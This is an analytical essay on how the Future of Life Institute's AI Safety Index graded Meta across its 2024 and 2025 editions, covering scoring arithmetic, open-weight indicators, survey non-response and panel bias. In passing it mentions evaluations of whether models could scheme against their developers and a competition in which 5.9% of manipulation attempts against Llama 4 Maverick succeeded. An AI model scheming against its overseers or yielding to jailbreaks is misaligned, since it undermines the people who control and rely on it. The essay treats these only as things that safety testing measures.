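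### How the index turns evidence into grades

The institute's staff collect the evidence from model cards, research papers, company policies, press reports and the results of outsiders' safety tests. They also send every company a survey on subjects that companies seldom discuss in public. They enter their findings in grading sheets, which have an entry for each company under each indicator. An indicator is a single practice or result, such as running uplift studies or a score on a safety test. The first edition had 42 indicators, the second 33 and the third 35.

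Outside experts, mostly academics, then read the sheets and grade each company from A+ to F in the domains closest to their own expertise. Seven took part in 2024, six in July 2025 and eight in December 2025. The July edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), set no fixed weights for its indicators, so one panellist could base a risk assessment grade almost entirely on published test results while another could give more weight to outside testing.

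The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 1.0 for a D, 0 for an F), averages the panellists' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Two Fs and a D, for example, would give a domain score of 0.33. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the panellists disagreed.

Risk assessment makes up only a sixth of the total score. If the panel had given Meta an A for it in December 2025 and changed nothing else, Meta's total would have risen from 1.10 to 1.57, only a D+.

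The institute rounds down when it converts the averages back into letters. In July 2025, Meta scored 1.65 for current harms and received a D+ (1.3), although its score was closer to a C- (1.7). Under this rule, a D means at least 1.0 but less than 1.3. The 2024 totals follow the same rule, so Meta's 0.65 became an F although it was 0.05 short of a D-.

### Meta's grades in three editions

The table gives the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and from the July and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), with the panel's average scores in brackets.

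| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D (1.00) | D (1.18) |
| Current harms | D | D+ (1.65) | D+ (1.33) |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) |
| Existential safety | F | F (0.33) | F (0.33) |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- (0.85) | D (1.28) |
| Information sharing | F | D (1.00) | D- (0.85) |
| Total | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |

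"Current harms" covers models' results on safety tests, their resistance to jailbreaks, and issues such as user privacy. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety in any of the three editions.

Meta's best grade in the 2024 index was a D+ for risk assessment. The Chinese company Zhipu AI also got a D+ in that category, and xAI got an F. Meta had published its two Llama 3 uplift studies five months earlier. Its overall F came mainly from its three Fs, in safety frameworks, existential safety strategy, and transparency and communication. Meta had no safety framework at the time.

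xAI finished ahead of Meta despite having four Fs, because it got a C for transparency and communication. If Meta had matched that one grade, its total would have been at least 0.87, above xAI's 0.75.

Meta's total rose by 0.41 in July 2025, although its grade for risk assessment fell. Its new safety framework probably contributed most to the rise. The framework raised Meta's score for safety frameworks from below 0.7 to 1.5, which added between 0.13 and 0.25 to the total. The lower grade for risk assessment subtracted between 0.05 and 0.12. The higher total therefore does not reflect a better rating for Meta's testing.

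Meta moved from last place to fifth largely because the institute added DeepSeek, which finished last, and Zhipu's score fell from 1.11 to 0.62. Meta's tests had even less to do with this change in rank. xAI stayed ahead of Meta.

In December 2025 Meta's total score rose slightly, but the company dropped a place because Zhipu, now called Z.ai, climbed to 1.12. By then Meta no longer had one of the most capable models. The institute kept Meta in the index for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in research towards superintelligence.

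The smaller score changes are hard to interpret because the indicators also changed. Between July and December, for example, the institute moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. Meta had lobbied against several AI safety laws, so the move may partly explain why its governance score rose while its information sharing score fell.

### What the panel saw of Meta's tests

In the July sheets, the staff recorded "minimal details" and no quantitative results for the weapons and hacking tests mentioned in Meta's Llama 4 model card. They found no tests of whether the model could speed up AI research or scheme against its developers. The model card had about one page on severe risks, compared with 36 pages in Anthropic's, 16 in OpenAI's and eight in Google DeepMind's.

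The staff found equally little about elicitation. Meta did not say which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had, or whether testers used a version that does not refuse requests. It reported no outside testing before release. Its bug bounty program covered privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data, but not ways to get dangerous advice from a model.

The panel found that Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek lacked basic documentation on critical risks, but it gave Meta more credit than the other three. On the July scale, a D meant limited assessments that provide "low confidence in risk detection", and an F meant no credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities. The panel gave Meta a D for its short model card. The staff found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3, and xAI scored zero.

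The sheets list "None" for Meta under uplift studies. The panel praised Anthropic as the only company to test with human participants whether its flagship model could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Meta had used Llama 3 in a study of chemical and biological attacks, but the domain covers only each company's current flagship, and Meta's was now Llama 4.

That rule makes sense because an experiment with an old model cannot show how much a stronger one would help. It also means Meta's fall from D+ to D may reflect how little it published about one new model. In December the sheets listed no uplift study for any company's flagship model, including Anthropic's.

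The December panel was still judging Llama 4. The staff noted this time that Meta had designed its hacking tests around the threats it had identified, but they still found no method or scope for the chemical and biological tests. Meta's score rose from 1.00 to 1.18. Because the panel judged the same model on almost the same evidence, the rise probably came more from changes in the panel and its grading scale than from any change at Meta.

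xAI also scored 1.18, up from zero, after publishing test results for Grok 4. The panel noted that xAI gave a little more detail than Meta on how it set up its tests and on their results. The equal scores suggest that a few published figures were not worth much to the panel without broader tests or named outside testers.

The December sheets also left out some relevant evidence. Meta's Code World Model report included scores for Llama 4 Maverick, the version the panel was assessing, and appeared more than six weeks before the institute stopped collecting material on 8 November. The entries on Meta's testing rely on the model card and include none of those scores. The scores might not have changed the grade, but they would have given the panel some results to judge.

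### Where open release counted

Several indicators concerned open release, and some of them favoured it.

| Indicator | Domain | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Current harms | A fault, if users can train the safeguards away |
| Elicitation | Risk assessment | A reason to include fine-tuning in the tests |
| User privacy | Current harms | A benefit, because users can run the model on their own machines |
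| Supporting external safety research | Existential safety | A benefit, because outsiders can study the model |

The lack of "tamper-resistant safeguards", meaning protections that survive retraining, counted most clearly against Meta. Its entry in both 2025 editions states that it had fully released Llama 4 Maverick without them. The July panel criticised Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek for increasing risks in this way. This criticism is largely an objection to open release itself.

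Under the indicator on elicitation, the institute's July sheets recommended training a model on dangerous subjects before testing it, "especially if model weights will be made generally available". Like Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had not reported such training, but they had tested versions of their models that do not refuse requests, and users could not retrain their flagship models on their own hardware.

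The July panel credited Meta's open release with giving the highest level of privacy to people who run a model themselves, because they don't have to send their questions to the developer. The December sheets also listed Meta's published weights as support for outside safety research. Two panellists questioned this credit because they thought releasing the weights of the most advanced models might do more harm than good.

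The institute also became more critical of open release in its advice to Meta. In July it advised the company to spend more on safety research, particularly on tamper-resistant safeguards for open models, which Meta could have done while continuing to publish every model. In December it asked for "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

The distinction between frontier and other models helped OpenAI. The December sheets described OpenAI's frontier weights as "protected", although the company had published gpt-oss without tamper-resistant safeguards. The staff classed gpt-oss as "non-frontier" and Llama 4 Maverick as "frontier", even though gpt-oss had beaten Maverick on all four biology tests in Meta's Code World Model report. "Frontier" apparently meant a company's own best model, so the indicator did not measure which published weights were most dangerous.

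Even so, companies with open flagship models did not always score badly on current harms, the domain that contained the fine-tuning indicator. In July Meta scored 1.65 and xAI, whose flagship was closed, scored 1.5. In December DeepSeek scored 1.67, Meta 1.33 and Z.ai 1.00, while xAI scored 0.57.

Meta's other results in the domain were mixed. On a Stanford collection of safety tests, Maverick scored 0.91 out of 1, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a competition run with the UK's AI Security Institute, 5.9% of attempts to manipulate Maverick succeeded, the highest rate among the four models listed. Maverick and Gemini apparently both refused none of the hazardous virology questions used in December. These results could explain a D+ even without a large penalty for open weights.

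### The ranking without the fine-tuning indicator

To test whether open release put Meta in last place in 2024, one can remove the current harms domain and average the other five. This assumes that the fine-tuning indicator belonged to that domain in 2024, as it did in both 2025 editions.

Meta's overall score of 0.65 works out to 3.9 points across six domains, and xAI's 0.75 works out to 4.5. Both companies got a D for current harms, which accounts for between 1.0 and 1.3 of each company's points.

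- Meta's average over five domains is between (3.9 − 1.3) / 5 = 0.52 and (3.9 − 1.0) / 5 = 0.58.
- xAI's is between (4.5 − 1.3) / 5 = 0.64 and (4.5 − 1.0) / 5 = 0.70.

Meta stays last even with its highest possible score and xAI's lowest. Its average also falls, because it did better in current harms than in most other domains.

The calculation cannot show what Meta would have scored for current harms if it had kept its model weights private. Meta would have needed about 0.6 more points in that domain, or roughly two steps on the letter scale, to match xAI. Because the grades are confidential and the indicators have no fixed weighting, nobody outside the panel can rule out that this indicator lowered Meta's score by that much. But for that to happen, the indicator would have had to outweigh many of the domain's other results, and Meta would also have had to lose the credit it gets for private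 hosting.

The 2025 results are exact because they use the published decimals. The table's last column shows Meta's average without information sharing, which the 2024 edition called transparency and communication.

| Edition | Published total | Without current harms | Without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.65, last of six | 0.52–0.58, last | 0.64–0.78, fifth |
| July 2025 | 1.06, fifth of seven | 0.94, fifth | 1.07, fourth |
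| December 2025 | 1.10, sixth of eight | 1.05, sixth | 1.15, fourth |

Removing the information sharing domain improves Meta's place every time, while removing current harms never changes it. In 2025 the panel marked Meta down on information sharing because the company's leaders publicly played down extreme risks. Meta had also not submitted a report on its risk management to the G7 countries' voluntary scheme. By December the domain included Meta's lobbying against the EU's AI Act, California's safety bill SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

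Most of these criticisms concern Meta's general conduct, not its tests of Llama 4.

Meta's position looks more stable in the two domains most closely related to testing, risk assessment and safety frameworks. Meta ranks fourth in both 2025 editions when only these two domains are averaged. In 2024 its letter grades in them were the same as Zhipu's, and only the three leading companies did better. Meta was still far behind third place. In December 2025 it averaged 1.40, while Google DeepMind averaged 2.57.

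### The survey Meta did not answer

The institute sent its survey to companies on 28 May 2025 and again on 13 October, and gave them about three weeks to respond each time. The survey had 34 questions, including six on outside testing before release. Meta did not respond either time.

In July, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek had not answered either, though Anthropic still ranked first and Google DeepMind third. Kulp (2025) reported for Fortune, in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had replied by December, and that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not.

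Meta lost some credit under information sharing because answering the questions is itself an indicator. Its silence may also have lowered its score for risk assessment. In its answers, Z.ai described tests by a Chinese government institute and said outside testers could publish their findings without its approval. The panel praised that policy, and Z.ai's score for risk assessment rose from 0.35 to 1.50. xAI said outsiders had tested its model but did not name them. The staff could not verify either company's account.

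Meta's entry on outside testing was blank, so the panel could not tell whether Meta had skipped outside testing of Llama 4 before release or merely not reported it. Meta could easily have told the institute about any such testing, though reporting that there had been none would not have helped its grade.

Kulp's article quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, at length but includes no comment from Meta. The institute's description of its method doesn't mention giving companies a chance to dispute provisional grades, which Stanford's transparency index did.

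### Whether the index is fair to Meta

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is not neutral about AI. In the online version of the July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), Tegmark concluded that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for legally binding safety standards. Low grades support that argument. The institute also recruited public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, to sign a statement against building superintelligence.

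To limit its own influence, the institute leaves the grading to outsiders, whom it chooses partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. But many of them share its concerns. David Krueger, who served on all three panels, works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. On the web page of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), he called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predicted such a disaster had no strategy to prevent it.

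Krueger's opinion does not make his grades wrong, and a panel that wanted all companies to do badly would have no obvious reason to put Meta below xAI. The choice of indicators is more of a problem. In December 2025 the institute added one on whether a company had endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This indicator does not measure testing, since a company could test its models impeccably and still refuse to sign.

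This indicator might have changed Meta's rank. The panel gave Z.ai credit because its leadership had endorsed the statement. Z.ai finished 0.02 points ahead of Meta, which equals about 0.12 points in the sum of the six domain scores. If the endorsement raised Z.ai's information sharing score by more than 0.12 points, Meta would have come fifth instead of sixth without it.

This objection applies much less to the evidence on Llama 4. Anyone can see that the model card contains no test results for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman and the Stanford team also noticed this gap. Because they were all reading the same document, their agreement confirms only that Meta published no results there, not that it tested badly.

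The institute acknowledges this limit. It cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and it has to assume that companies' reports are true.

How serious this is depends on what the grade means. In July, the risk assessment scale mostly measured confidence that a company would detect a dangerous capability. An outsider who had seen no results should have had little confidence that Meta would, however good its private tests were, so a D was reasonable. In December, the institute redefined a D as "fragmented assessments" with weak validity and elicitation, no external review and poorly controlled serious harms. The panel could not have known all of that about Llama 4 from a page of text.

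Panellists also have wide discretion, as the grades for safety frameworks show. SaferAI's scores in the July sheets were 26% for Meta, 22% for Google DeepMind and 19% for xAI, but the panel gave all three companies 1.5. One panellist said they put more weight on how companies treat and govern risks, because understanding a risk achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. That weighting worked against Meta, which had done best on identifying and analysing risks.

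The same sheets show that SaferAI gave Meta 19% for risk treatment, but the 22% total that TIME reported implies a score of 4%. The two totals must therefore come from different versions of the ratings. In December the institute kept SaferAI's criteria but had its own panel do all the scoring.

Small gaps between companies' scores are unreliable because panellists use their own discretion in grading. If four panellists graded each domain in December 2025, one of them raising Meta's grade by a single step, from D to D+, would have added 0.075 to its score in that domain. Two such changes anywhere in the index would have put Meta ahead of Z.ai. For Meta to reach Google DeepMind's 2.08, every panellist would have had to raise every grade they gave it by about three steps.
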